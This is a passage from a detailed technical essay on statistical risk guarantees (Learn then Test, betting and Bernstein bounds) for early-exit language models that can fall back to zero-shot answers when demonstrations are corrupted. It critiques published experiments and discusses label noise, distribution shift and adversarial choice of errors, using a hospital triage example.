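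The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value also doesn't account for how little the losses vary. In the hospital example, 87% of answers don't change, so 87% of the rescaled losses equal 0.5. The variance of all the rescaled losses is 0.032, while a loss that was always 0 or 1 with the same average would have a variance of 0.25.

The problem is worst for a threshold at which the model always gives the zero-shot answer, so the excess loss is zero on every prompt. After rescaling, the average excess loss is 0.5 and the limit is 0.525. With 1,000 prompts the p-value is about 0.16, so the threshold fails at δ = 0.05. It needs about 1,780 prompts to pass.

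That threshold needs no test, but thresholds slightly below it have the same difficulty, since nearly all their prompts fall back too. With 1,000 prompts, a fixed sequence that starts at the cautious end of the grid could stop almost immediately, even if a threshold further down would pass easily. To avoid this, the sequence can start from the threshold that looked best in earlier, separate data.

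The clipped loss lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no rescaling. If none of the n calibration prompts has a spoiled answer, the p-value is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59.

Clipping raises the average loss. The hospital's clipped risk of 0.055 is above the tolerance, and a larger calibration set would only make this clearer. The signed test passes the same threshold with 2,000 prompts because it includes the corrections in the average.

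The clipped test can also be more likely to pass than the signed test. Suppose a different set of demonstrations corrects 3% of answers and spoils 2%. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the clipped test passes if at most 38 answers are spoiled, which is almost certain because about 20 are expected. The signed test passes only if the average excess loss is −0.018 or lower, which has about a 14% chance.

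The clipped risk is never lower than the signed risk, so any threshold that passes the clipped test also meets the guarantee for the signed risk. A user who expects few changed answers can decide beforehand to run the clipped test, even if the guarantee is for the signed loss. Running both and reporting whichever passes would count as two tests.

### Bounds that take advantage of low variance

Other bounds remove most of the penalty for rescaling. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved a family of limits that use the variance in the data itself. In the version that Bates and colleagues give, the risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

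R̂ + σ̂ · √( 2 · log(2/δ) / n ) + 7 · log(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) ),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the calibration losses. A threshold passes if this limit is at most ε′. When the losses hardly vary, the middle term almost disappears, and the last one shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter limits from an imaginary game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, prompt by prompt, that the loss will be below ε′. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by

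1 − ν · (ℓ′ − ε′),

where the stake ν is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier losses. If the true risk is above ε′, the game is unfavourable, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So if the gambler turns one unit into 20, the user can reject the pessimistic hypothesis at δ = 0.05. One divided by the highest amount reached is a valid p-value, so it works with any of the corrections for many tests.

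With the always-zero-shot threshold, every rescaled loss is 0.5, which is 0.025 below the limit, so at full stake the gambler's money grows by 2.5% per prompt. It reaches 20 after 122 prompts, or 123 under the rule that Bates and colleagues use, which starts with smaller stakes. The gambler can bet heavily because the losses are steady. When losses vary more, the rule lowers the stake, since a few bad results could otherwise wipe out the winnings.

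*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that one way of choosing the stake gives intervals like Hoeffding's and another gives empirical Bernstein intervals, which connects the game to these older bounds.

The next table shows how many calibration prompts each test needs at δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05. The counts are for a single threshold, when the calibration results match the true rates and, for the betting bound, the changed answers are spread evenly through the data.

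| Test | Always zero-shot | The hospital's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Signed loss, Hoeffding–Bentkus | About 1,780 | About 950 |
| Signed loss, empirical Bernstein | 346 | About 590 |
| Signed loss, betting | 123 | About 170 |
| Clipped loss | 59 | No number is enough |

In simulations with a million repetitions per setting, Bates and colleagues found that the betting bound clearly performed best for losses that take more than two values, and was about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for losses of 0 or 1. The usual confidence interval based on a bell curve can be even tighter, but it has no guarantee for finite samples. It failed in the simulations when the true average was small, unless the sample was large.

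Wynn and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. Their rescaling proof doesn't depend on that choice, so a hospital could keep their system and loss and change only the p-value. For a signed loss with few changed answers, this is probably the easiest improvement available.

### How large the calibration set should be

Bates and colleagues suggest 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples. Their rule of thumb is that the upper limit on the risk should be within 10% of the true risk. That takes around 1,000 examples when the limit is 0.1, a few thousand at 0.01 and about 10,000 at 0.001.

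This rule doesn't carry over to signed excess loss, because the risk can be close to zero or negative, and being within 10% of zero is meaningless. A more useful measure is the probability that a good threshold passes the test. The next table gives this probability for the hospital's threshold under the Hoeffding–Bentkus test. The threshold's true risk stays at −0.02, but the calibration average now varies from one draw to another.

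| Calibration prompts | One test: highest average that passes | One test: chance of passing | Bonferroni over 100: highest average that passes | Bonferroni over 100: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.048 | 5% | −0.112 | Close to 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.018 | 59% | −0.064 | Below 0.1% |
| 2,000 | +0.002 | Over 99% | −0.031 | 9% |
| 5,000 | +0.020 | Over 99% | −0.001 | Over 99% |

With 500 prompts, the system must beat zero-shot by nearly five points in the calibration data to show that it is no more than five points worse. The guarantee still holds at that size, but the hospital would usually get no threshold. To be confident of passing, the hospital needs about 2,000 prompts for a single test, or several thousand with a Bonferroni correction over 100 tests.

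The required number of prompts depends much more on the tolerance ε than on the failure probability δ. For a clipped loss with no spoiled answers, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number from 59 to 90, while halving ε to 0.025 instead raises it to 119. For a signed loss at the always-zero-shot threshold, halving ε raises the number from about 1,780 to about 7,050 with Hoeffding–Bentkus, but only from 123 to about 245 with the betting bound.

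### Mistakes that invalidate the guarantee

Fixed-sequence testing can use any order that wasn't chosen from the calibration losses. Testing the thresholds in order of their p-values, lowest first, invalidates the guarantee. If 100 unsafe thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99% of the time, and sorting would put a passing one first. Dropping thresholds from the grid because they did badly on the calibration data has the same effect. When no order is obvious, Angelopoulos and colleagues set aside part of the data to learn one and run the tests on the rest.

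Changing ε after seeing the calibration results can also invalidate the guarantee. A hospital that finds no threshold at ε = 0.05 might try 0.06, then 0.07, and report the first success as if it had chosen that tolerance in advance. With fixed-sequence testing, each new tolerance gives an unsafe threshold another chance to pass. To leave ε open, the hospital can instead compute an upper limit on the risk of each of the m thresholds, each with failure probability δ/m. All the limits then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the hospital can look at them before choosing ε. Someone still has to decide whether that much harm is acceptable, because the limits only describe what the system can do.

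Test data no longer provide an independent check once they influence a choice. If a hospital calibrates a threshold, sees it fail on the test set, adjusts the prompt and tries again, the test set has become calibration data without any correction for the extra attempts. The same problem arises if the hospital uses test results to choose the confidence score, the earliest permitted exit or the wording of the prompt. Wynn and colleagues chose the halfway cut-off after seeing results on the datasets they also used for evaluation. This probably did little harm, because it was one coarse choice that worked on all eight classification datasets. A hospital with a single small dataset should make such choices on separate data, or include the alternatives in the grid and correct for them.

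Finally, the Learn then Test guarantee holds even when no threshold survives testing, but that outcome should not count as a success. A procedure that always returned nothing would also satisfy the guarantee. When no threshold survives, the hospital can fall back on zero-shot answers and truthfully report a risk of zero. A report on a calibrated system should therefore state how often the procedure found no threshold and how often the chosen threshold led to a zero-shot answer.

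## Reading the experimental results

The Learn then Test guarantee is proved mathematically, so experiments are not needed to establish it. They can reveal a mistake in the code or a broken assumption. They also measure quantities the proof does not determine, such as how much accuracy the system keeps, how often it ignores its demonstrations and how much harm remains on corrupted prompts.

### The classification experiments

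Wynn and colleagues used eight public datasets of short texts. Three cover opinions in film reviews, financial news and tweets about feminism. Two are for detecting hate speech in tweets, and one of these contains tweets about atheism. The other three are for sorting news by topic, questions by the type of answer they need, and short descriptions into sports, animals and plants.

The experiments all followed the same steps, and four models were run on each dataset: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and the LayerSkip version of each. The 32 model-dataset combinations are not independent tests, because each LayerSkip model has much in common with the Llama model it builds on.

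1. Split the dataset at random into a calibration half and a test half.
2. Build a prompt for each item, with demonstrations from the same dataset. The item itself is never among them, so the model cannot copy the answer.
3. Keep the correct labels in half of the prompts and permute them in the other half.
4. Use the calibration half to choose one threshold for the whole mix.
5. Compute the average excess loss on the test half.

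With the signed loss, the average risk over 100 experiments stayed below the tolerance ε for every model, dataset and value of ε tested. The clipped loss also kept the average risk below ε, but usually by a wider margin, so the signed loss came closer to the level of harm the user had agreed to accept. The average risk also stayed below ε when 5, 10, 25 or 90% of prompts were corrupted, with the same mix of clean and corrupted prompts in both halves.

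An unprotected model would easily pass on some of these mixes. In Krishna Kumar's tests of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correct demonstrations raised average accuracy by about 10 points over zero-shot and inverted ones lowered it by about 17. An unprotected model with those averages would have the following risk.

| Corrupted share of prompts | Average excess loss without protection |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.084 |
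| 10% | −0.071 |
| 25% | −0.031 |
| 50% | 0.035 |
| 90% | 0.141 |

With ε = 0.05, this model would stay within tolerance until about 56% of its prompts were corrupted, so only the 90% mix would test the protection. Individual tasks can be harder. On the film reviews of SST-2, Krishna Kumar's figures imply an excess loss of about 0.20 for the even mix. Wynn and colleagues used different models and substitute labels, so these numbers are only a rough guide to their experiments. They compare the accuracy of early exit and the full model but do not plot the full model's risk, so it is hard to tell how much of the safety margin came from their method.

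On the financial news dataset, the risk is exactly zero at the strictest tolerances (the smallest values of ε), which Wynn and colleagues interpret as the system defaulting to zero-shot. The guarantee holds there, but the user gains nothing from good demonstrations. The system defaulted to zero-shot much less often with the signed loss than with the clipped loss. Wynn and colleagues report the percentage of defaults only for question answering, so for classification a reader has to judge the frequency from the plots.

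### Average risk and the failure probability

An average risk below ε is weak evidence that the guarantee holds, because δ limits how often the chosen threshold has a risk above ε. Suppose 100 experiments with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 produce 70 thresholds with a risk of 0.03 and 30 with a risk of 0.08. The average risk is 0.045, which is below ε, but 30% of the thresholds have a risk above ε, and the procedure should choose such a threshold at most 10% of the time.

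Error bars may not show the problem. Wynn and colleagues shade one standard error around each average, which shows how precisely they know the average, not how much individual experiments vary. In the example, the standard error is about 0.002, so the whole band would be below 0.05. Jazbec and colleagues shade the standard deviation in their language experiments, and in the example that band would reach 0.068. With 100 experiments, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so widening Wynn and colleagues' bands tenfold shows roughly where individual results fell.

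Counting the failures would be a more direct check. If δ were 0.1 and the 100 experiments were independent, at most ten would fail on average, and 16 or more would fail only about 4% of the time. Sixteen failures would therefore suggest a mistake somewhere.

Even this count can be wrong, because the test set gives only an estimate of the risk. If losses vary as much as in the hospital example, the average over 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 0.011. A threshold with a true risk of 0.045 would then appear to break a tolerance of 0.05 about a third of the time. Repeatedly splitting one dataset makes the count even less reliable, because the test half is unusually hard whenever the calibration half is unusually easy. A tester can avoid both problems by also running the code on simulated losses, where the tester sets the true risk.

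The expected number of failures also depends on the correction for multiple tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a Bonferroni correction typically makes the error rate much lower than δ, while fixed-sequence testing can come close to δ. Wynn and colleagues state neither δ nor the correction, so a reader doesn't know what failure rate to compare their results with. Jazbec and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote Wynn and colleagues' later paper, state that δ is 0.1 and give their calibration sizes, but they too report averages instead of counting failures.

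None of this is evidence that the method violates its guarantee. The Hoeffding–Bentkus test is conservative, especially for a signed loss that rarely changes, so the true failure rate is probably well below δ, though the published curves are not enough to confirm this.

### Layers saved compared with clipping

With ε = 0.05, the system used 53% fewer layers with the signed loss than with the clipped loss, averaged across all the classification datasets and models. Both versions have the same exits and fallback, and differ only in the resulting threshold. The figure therefore measures how clipping affects the number of layers used, not how many fewer layers the system uses than an ordinary model.

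It is also unclear how Wynn and colleagues counted the layers. The earliest exit in their 32-layer models is layer 16, so a prompt that doesn't trigger the fallback uses between 16 and 32 layers. If those were the only layers counted, no version could use over 50% fewer layers than another, so an average reduction of 53% would be impossible. The count may include the second run after a fallback, or cover only the layers where the model can exit.

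The difference matters to anyone who hopes to save computation. If clipping made every prompt fall back, and the count included both runs, clipping would use 64 layers per prompt. A 53% reduction would leave about 30 layers, only slightly fewer than the 32 an ordinary model uses. If clipping used 32 layers, the largest possible saving over it would be only 50%.

In their introduction, Wynn and colleagues describe the result as a speedup of more than 50% "across all tasks". An average of 53% doesn't establish that every task exceeded 50%, and layers are only a rough measure of time.

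Jazbec and colleagues do measure savings against the full model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their image classifiers used about 46% fewer layers with a high-probability guarantee at ε = 0.05, and about 61% fewer when the guarantee held only on average. The calibration used only 100 examples. Those classifiers didn't face corrupted demonstrations and could exit earlier in the network, so the numbers can't be applied to language models.

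Clipping is also a fairly weak baseline. In 2024, Jazbec and colleagues had already kept negative losses by using Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting bound, and got larger savings than Learn then Test with clipping. Their procedure needs a risk that only falls as the threshold rises, but the bound also works inside Learn then Test. A comparison with that combination would have shown how much of the benefit comes from keeping negative losses and how much a better bound could add.

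### Question answering with misleading passages

The ninth task, SQuAD v2.0, uses passages instead of demonstrations as context, and the passages for its "unanswerable" questions are misleading. The model is T5-Large, and the main experiments again use an even mix of helpful and misleading context. The average risk stayed below ε here too.

In the zero-shot setting, T5-Large receives only the question and answers from what it learned in training. It has fewer than a billion parameters and probably gets few of these questions right, so "no worse than zero-shot" is a low standard. Useful passages can also improve many answers, and with a signed loss those gains offset the harm from misleading passages.

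This probably explains why the advantage over clipping was greatest on SQuAD, at up to 81.8% fewer layers. At λ = 0.5, zero-shot gave the better answer on about 11% of questions in an even mix. If each of those cases had an excess loss of 1, the clipped risk would be 0.11, and a user with ε = 0.05 would need a different threshold. Partial credit would lower that figure, and the signed risk would be lower still because it also counts the gains. The 81.8% saving is a maximum, so it is not comparable with the 53% average for classification.

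The reference answers add some uncertainty. SQuAD has no list of valid answers to its unanswerable questions, so Wynn and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five for each. A wrong reference answer can make a good response look harmful or a harmful one look good. Where a question has no true answer, the score measures agreement with GPT-5. Zhou and Li corrected many triage labels that a model had assigned, which suggests that it would be worthwhile to have a person check a sample of the reference answers.

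The system fell back to zero-shot on 3.0% of misleading questions and 0.9% of answerable ones at the thresholds set by the procedure. The zero-shot answer was better in 71% of the fallbacks on misleading questions. Wynn and colleagues take this to confirm that the system intervenes "precisely when needed".

The figures show that a fallback on a misleading question usually helps but seldom happens. Of 1,000 misleading questions, about 30 would trigger a fallback, and about 21 of those would get a better answer as a result. At λ = 0.5, zero-shot was better on about 200 out of 1,000. The fallback therefore seems to help in only about a tenth of the cases where zero-shot would have been better, though the comparison is approximate because the thresholds may differ.

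When misleading passages are rare, most fallbacks would discard useful passages. If 5% of passages were misleading and the two fallback rates stayed the same, about 85% of fallbacks would do so. The harm might be small, because fewer than 1% of useful passages would be lost, but Wynn and colleagues don't report how often discarding a useful passage made the answer worse.

The system stops early when a layer is confident, which happens with good demonstrations as well as bad ones, and ignores the context when no layer is confident enough. A misleading passage that makes the model confident in a wrong answer therefore won't trigger the fallback. In the conference's summary for general readers, Wynn and colleagues compare the method to an emergency brake and write that it stops early or ignores the user's input if it detects that the extra information is doing harm, but the system has no such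 detector.

### Risk on corrupted prompts alone

Wynn and colleagues also plot the risk separately for correct and incorrect demonstrations. The risk on corrupted prompts can exceed ε even when the risk over all prompts is within it. Clipping makes the system more cautious and so may protect these prompts better, but the risk on them can still exceed ε. They don't report how many models and datasets had this problem or how far the risk exceeded ε.

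The results suggest clipping for users who care more about safety on bad prompts than about the gains from good ones. For the hospital, separate tests on the clean and the corrupted calibration prompts would be better. The experiments don't include this option, so we don't know how much accuracy it would lose.

Wynn and colleagues also looked for thresholds that work with both correct and incorrect demonstrations. A threshold qualified if it kept at least 95% of the accuracy gain from correct demonstrations and beat the full model with incorrect ones. If correct demonstrations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the system has to reach at least 79.5%. Most of the datasets had such thresholds. Some thresholds still qualified when the researchers resampled the data and required every point in the confidence interval to meet both conditions.

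Beating the full model is an easier test than staying close to zero-shot. Suppose zero-shot accuracy is 70% and wrong demonstrations reduce the full model's accuracy to 50%. A threshold that gives 52% on those prompts would beat the full model, although its excess loss relative to zero-shot would be 0.18. The analysis therefore shows that early exit can reduce the damage with little loss of performance on good prompts, but not that the remaining damage is within a user's tolerance.

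### Which part of the system does the work

The system has two protections, early exit and the zero-shot fallback, and the risk-control experiments always use them together. The accuracy comparison with the full model gives some evidence that early exit helps by itself. But no experiment chooses a threshold with one protection switched off, so it is unclear how much each contributes to keeping the risk below ε.

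Four systems would be enough to find out.

| System | If confidence reaches λ | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Last layer's answer | Last layer's answer |
| Early exit only | Answer from the first confident layer | Last layer's answer |
| Fallback only | Last layer's answer | Zero-shot answer |
| Both | Answer from the first confident layer | Zero-shot answer |

The fallback-only system is the simple switch that a hospital could use with a closed model. If it kept nearly as much accuracy as the combined system, there would be little reason to require access to the model's layers, except to save computation.

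The existing results suggest that the relative contributions of the fallback and early exit vary. On SQuAD, the fallback affects at most about 3% of questions, so it can account for only a small part of the result. In classification with a very strict tolerance, the system uses the fallback for every input, and early exit contributes nothing.

### Untested prompts and newer models

Wynn and colleagues did not test prompts like the nurse's, with one wrong label among several right ones. The guarantee would still apply if the calibration set contained such prompts as often as they occur in use, but how useful the system would be is untested. One wrong label probably does less harm than eight, but it may also affect the model's confidence less, which would make harmful prompts harder to separate from helpful ones with any threshold.

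The paper's text also omits the number of demonstrations per prompt, which a reader would have to look for in the released code. Without it, one cannot tell how severe the corruption was, because forty permuted labels can do much more damage than four. The gains from correct labels also depend on this number.

The models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. T5 dates from 2019, Llama 2 from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. The proof applies to a model of any size, but the savings and accuracy may not carry over to newer models. A newer model may have a better zero-shot answer to fall back on, which would make the baseline more valuable. It may also follow a consistent false rule more readily, as the larger models did in Gao and Gao's tests. Repeating the work on newer open-weight models of similar size should be affordable, because the original experiments needed only four A100 GPUs.

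### What to report

Someone who offers a guarantee of this kind should report:

- the loss, the baseline and the zero-shot accuracy, so that users can judge whether staying close to zero-shot is good enough;
- ε, δ, the grid of thresholds and the correction for multiple tests, with confirmation that they were fixed before calibration;
- the number of calibration prompts, the number of demonstrations in each, the corrupted share π, the label-flip rate η within corrupted prompts and how the errors arose;
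- how many repeated experiments broke ε, along with the average risk and its standard deviation;
- how often no threshold passed, and how often the chosen threshold led to a zero-shot answer;
- risk and accuracy for clean and corrupted prompts separately, with counts of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right;
- the same results for the full model without protection, and for early exit and the fallback separately;
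- computation compared with the full model, including the extra run after a fallback;
- the exact model version and prompt format.

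## Checking that the guarantee still holds in use

The guarantee covers later prompts only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Wynn and colleagues leave mismatches between the two to future work, and they warn that automated risk control can give users a false sense of security if nobody monitors it. A hospital therefore has to check the assumptions itself, before and after it starts using a threshold.

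### When the share of corrupted prompts changes

In the hospital example, the signed risk is −0.10 on clean prompts and 0.06 on corrupted ones. If only the corrupted share π changes, the overall risk is

R(π) = −0.10 · (1 − π) + 0.06 · π = −0.10 + 0.16π.

This reaches the tolerance of 0.05 when π is about 94%, so a hospital that calibrated at 50% is unlikely to exceed it because of a change in the mix.

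It is safe only because this threshold happens to lose just six points on corrupted prompts, which a test on the overall average doesn't require. Suppose the hospital had calibrated when 5% of prompts were corrupted, and had chosen a threshold that loses 40 points on those. The overall risk would be −0.10 + 0.50π. That is −0.075 at calibration, which passes easily, but it exceeds 0.05 once π is above 30%. For any threshold with R_corrupted above ε and R_clean below it, the breaking point is

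π* = (ε − R_clean) / (R_corrupted − R_clean).

A hospital that records which calibration prompts are corrupted can estimate π* and report it with the threshold. To find out how close its current prompts are to π*, the hospital has to check the demonstrations in a random sample of them.

### Requiring a threshold to pass in both groups

The dependence on π disappears if a single threshold has to pass separately on the clean and the corrupted calibration prompts. A hospital that corrupts the prompts itself knows which ones are corrupted, so nobody has to search the demonstrations for errors.

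1. For each labelled calibration question, build one prompt with correct demonstrations and another with the same demonstrations but wrong labels.
2. Compute the excess loss of both prompts at every threshold.
3. Compute one p-value per group for each threshold, and keep the larger of the two.
4. Correct for the number of thresholds as usual, and choose among those that pass.

If a threshold is unsafe in one group, that group's p-value is unlikely to be low, and the larger of the two p-values is at least as high. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the larger p-value is valid even if the two groups aren't independent. The same questions can therefore appear in both groups, so the hospital needs no extra reference answers.

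With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold then keeps the risk within ε in both groups, and therefore overall for every π, even if π changes from day to day. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) uses the same reasoning for sets of possible answers. The sets contain the right answer often enough for each of several sources, such as hospitals, and therefore for any mixture of them, even if nobody knows which source a new patient comes from.

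The argument is sound if nothing changes within each group. In calibration, every question has the same chance of getting wrong demonstrations. In use, the errors might all be in the children's ward, so the corrupted group would have a different mix of patients than it had in calibration. The hospital could add a group for each ward if it has enough questions from each.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of error the hospital simulated. A threshold that passes with permuted labels may fail with confusable errors, or with one wrong label among eight. Milder corruption isn't always easier to handle, because it may leave the model more confident in a wrong answer. The hospital can simulate several kinds of error and require a threshold to pass for all of them. The guarantee then covers any mixture of those kinds, without dividing δ between them. But if a good threshold has a 90% chance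 of passing for each of five kinds of error, and the results are independent, it passes for all five only 59% of the time.

More data can help a threshold pass the test, but the hospital's current threshold would fail however many prompts it used, because its risk of 0.06 on corrupted prompts is above the tolerance. Suppose a more cautious threshold spoils 4% of answers on corrupted prompts and corrects 3%, for a risk of 0.01. At δ = 0.05, and if the calibration results match the true rates, this threshold would need about 2,800 corrupted prompts to pass a single Hoeffding–Bentkus test and about 300 to pass the betting test. If errors occur naturally in 5% of prompts, the hospital would have to collect about 6,000 prompts to find 300 corrupted ones, so simulating the errors saves a lot of work.

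Very small groups have too few examples to support a useful setting. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) study guarantees that hold on average over calibration draws, for losses that never increase as the threshold rises. With a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 0.05, their method returns the most cautious setting for any group with fewer than 19 examples. They prove that every deterministic rule with this guarantee must also return that setting for a group this small if all its examples have zero loss. The high-probability guarantee is stricter and needs 59 examples, even if all of them have zero loss.

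Methods that give each group its own settings have a further drawback. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), for instance, divides δ among the groups, so its method automates fewer decisions when there are many groups or the groups are small.

### When many prompts share the same demonstrations

The tests treat calibration prompts as independent draws, but a hospital ward may paste the same eight demonstrations into every prompt for months. A thousand prompts from ten wards would then contain only ten sets of demonstrations. If 5% of all such sets are corrupted, there is a 60% chance that all ten are clean. The hospital would then see no corruption during calibration and could badly underestimate the risk for wards that join later.

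This problem shows up as losses that cluster by ward. If the hospital plans to use only those ten sets, it can treat each one as a group and require the threshold to pass in all ten. If new sets will keep arriving, it should count each set's average loss as one observation, so that n is the number of sets rather than prompts. This difficulty doesn't arise in the same way in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, because they sampled a set of demonstrations for each input.

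### When the reference answers are wrong

The reference answers in the calibration set can also contain errors. Suppose a task has two classes, and each reference answer is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. When a reference answer is wrong, a right answer from the model looks wrong and a wrong one looks right, so a true loss of ℓ becomes 1 − ℓ. The expected measured loss is

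(1 − η) · ℓ + η · (1 − ℓ) = η + (1 − 2η) · ℓ.

Excess loss is the difference between two such losses, scored against the same reference answer. The first η cancels, which leaves

measured excess loss = (1 − 2η) × true excess loss.

With η = 0.1, a measured risk of 0.05 means a true risk of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. To keep the true risk within 0.05, the hospital has to lower ε to 0.04 before calibrating. If there are K classes and errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1, the factor of 0.8 becomes 1 − ηK/(K − 1). With four classes and η = 0.1, ε is then about 0.043.

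The first η doesn't cancel in an absolute error rate, so with η = 0.1, a true error rate of 5% is measured as 14%. Random labelling errors therefore make a limit on absolute error too cautious, whereas they make a limit on excess loss too lenient. Most of the published experiments cover the case where the limit is too cautious.

- *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates a model that judges which of two responses is better and may decline to answer. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random, its error rate stayed below the 10% limit and even fell as the noise increased. At 20%, though, many versions answered almost nothing.
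- *IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims from descriptions of images. Flipping 15% of the labels left the risk below its target but raised the share of cases in which the system abstained from 25% to 77%.
- Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels on ARC Challenge. The share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the share of trials that broke the limit fell from 11% to zero.

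A hospital should not take these results as reassurance about excess loss, because in its case the same kind of noise would lead it to accept a threshold that does too much harm.

Label errors that aren't random can also undermine the guarantees of prediction sets. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, about 5% of which differed from the majority view of about 50 people. The sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time and did so about 93% of the time. In simulations, however, coverage fell below the target when the errors moved the rarest classes into the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues note that such errors are not unusual in medicine, where annotators may mark rare abnormal cases as normal. The published version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal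 Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to general losses and finds that risk control stays conservative when the noise makes the data more variable. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also shows that label errors can either raise or lower coverage.

Excess loss is most dangerous to rely on when the demonstrations and the reference answers contain the same mistake. Suppose demonstrations that underrate urgency spoil 80 of 1,000 answers and correct none, so the true risk is 0.08. If the nurses who wrote the demonstrations also wrote the reference answers, and underrated 40 of those 80 patients there too, 40 spoiled answers look like corrections and cancel the other 40. The measured risk is then zero, although only 4% of the reference answers are wrong.

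One wrong reference answer can change a prompt's excess loss by at most 2, from +1 to −1. A hospital that knows only the rate η of its errors would therefore have to lower ε by 2η. If ε is 0.05, the lowered value reaches zero when 2.5% of the reference answers are wrong. Einbinder and colleagues also give a correction for any kind of noise, but say it may not be very useful because the size of the noise is hard to estimate.

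Methods that assume more about the noise lose less. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, estimate the threshold that clean labels would have given, with a finite-sample guarantee when label errors are spread evenly over the classes. These methods need the error rate, or a good estimate of it. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025), assuming too little noise made the intervals wider than necessary, and assuming too much made them too narrow. For excess loss the effect is reversed, because assuming too little noise leaves ε too high.

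A small audit gives only a rough error rate. When physicians rechecked 50 of the Korean nurses' ratings, they disagreed with four, or 8%. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 17%, and using that limit would tighten ε from 0.05 to about 0.033. The 5% chance that the limit is too low also has to be added to δ. All four errors were in the same direction, so a formula for random flips wouldn't strictly apply.

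Two papers offer better estimates. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds on the error in estimated flip rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) corrects the loss using labels from several unreliable annotators, but has no guarantee if the annotators' errors depend on the individual example or depend on one another in arbitrary ways.

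It may be simpler to correct only the labels that can affect the excess loss. When the answers with and without demonstrations are the same, the excess loss is zero whatever the label is. In a two-class version of the hospital example, the answers differ on 130 of 1,000 prompts, so experts need to recheck only those 130 labels. If the hospital is testing many thresholds, the experts have to recheck the label for every prompt on which the answers differ at any threshold. They shouldn't be told which answer came from which run, or which one the original label supports.

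### When patients or models change

Sometimes only the mix of patients changes, and the hospital knows the new proportions. Suppose flu patients made up 10% of the calibration prompts but now make up 30%. The hospital can give each flu prompt a weight of 3 and each other prompt a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so that the weighted calibration set has the new mix. A thousand weighted prompts are about as informative as 690 unweighted ones. The test also has to allow for weighted losses as large as 3, which makes it more conservative.

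Weighting requires the ratio of new to old frequency for every kind of input, which is easy to estimate for one known diagnosis but hard for free text. Weighting also assumes that the system performs as well on flu patients as it did before, and it can't help with kinds of patients who were absent from the calibration data. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) relaxes the common assumption that new cases are a mixture of the known sources, but it still requires that every kind of new input could have come from at least one of those sources.

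Other methods allow an unknown change and add a penalty for its size. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. For a signed loss between −1 and 1, a distance of d can raise the risk by up to 2d. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which screens DNA orders for hazardous sequences, estimated distances between 0.19 and 0.44 when the test sequences came from a family of organisms missing from the calibration data. At a distance of 0.19, a limit of 0.05 on excess loss would become 0.43, which is too high to be useful.

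A system can also adjust its threshold as it runs. UAT, introduced in *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025), tries each candidate threshold once, then favours those with high average rewards or few trials so far. The reward is the model's confidence multiplied by a reliability score from a second network, minus a penalty for each layer used, so UAT needs no labels during use. On tasks including classification, summarization and image captioning, UAT was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as the full model and lost less than 2% in performance.

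UAT solves a different problem from the hospital's, because its reward doesn't include the zero-shot answer. Its risk estimate also depends on how well the reliability network predicts whether an answer is right. If that network was trained without wrong demonstrations, UAT could favour a threshold at which such demonstrations lead the model to give wrong answers with high confidence. A hospital could train the network on corrupted prompts, but it would still need labelled cases to check whether the adjusted threshold keeps excess loss within ε.

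Methods that use labels for each adjustment need those labels to be correct. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) shows that the guarantees of standard online methods can fail when the feedback is corrupted, and proposes two versions that are more robust. If the feedback came from the same nurses whose demonstrations were wrong, the threshold could drift in the wrong direction.

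The hospital's own changes are easier to deal with. A new model version, a rewritten instruction or a different program for selecting demonstrations can change the losses, so the hospital should recalibrate before using any of them.

### When someone chooses the errors

Attackers can search for harmful prompts instead of drawing them at random, and they can do so after the hospital has fixed its threshold. In the hospital example, corrupted demonstrations spoil 9% of answers. If an attacker can try 20 alterations for one patient, and each has an independent 9% chance of spoiling the answer, the chance that at least one works is about 85%. The average over past prompts stays the same, but the excess loss for that patient is probably 1.

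Calibrating on both groups helps against an attacker who controls only how often the simulated errors occur, because the guarantee holds for every π. It gives no protection if the attacker can choose which errors to make or which patients to target.

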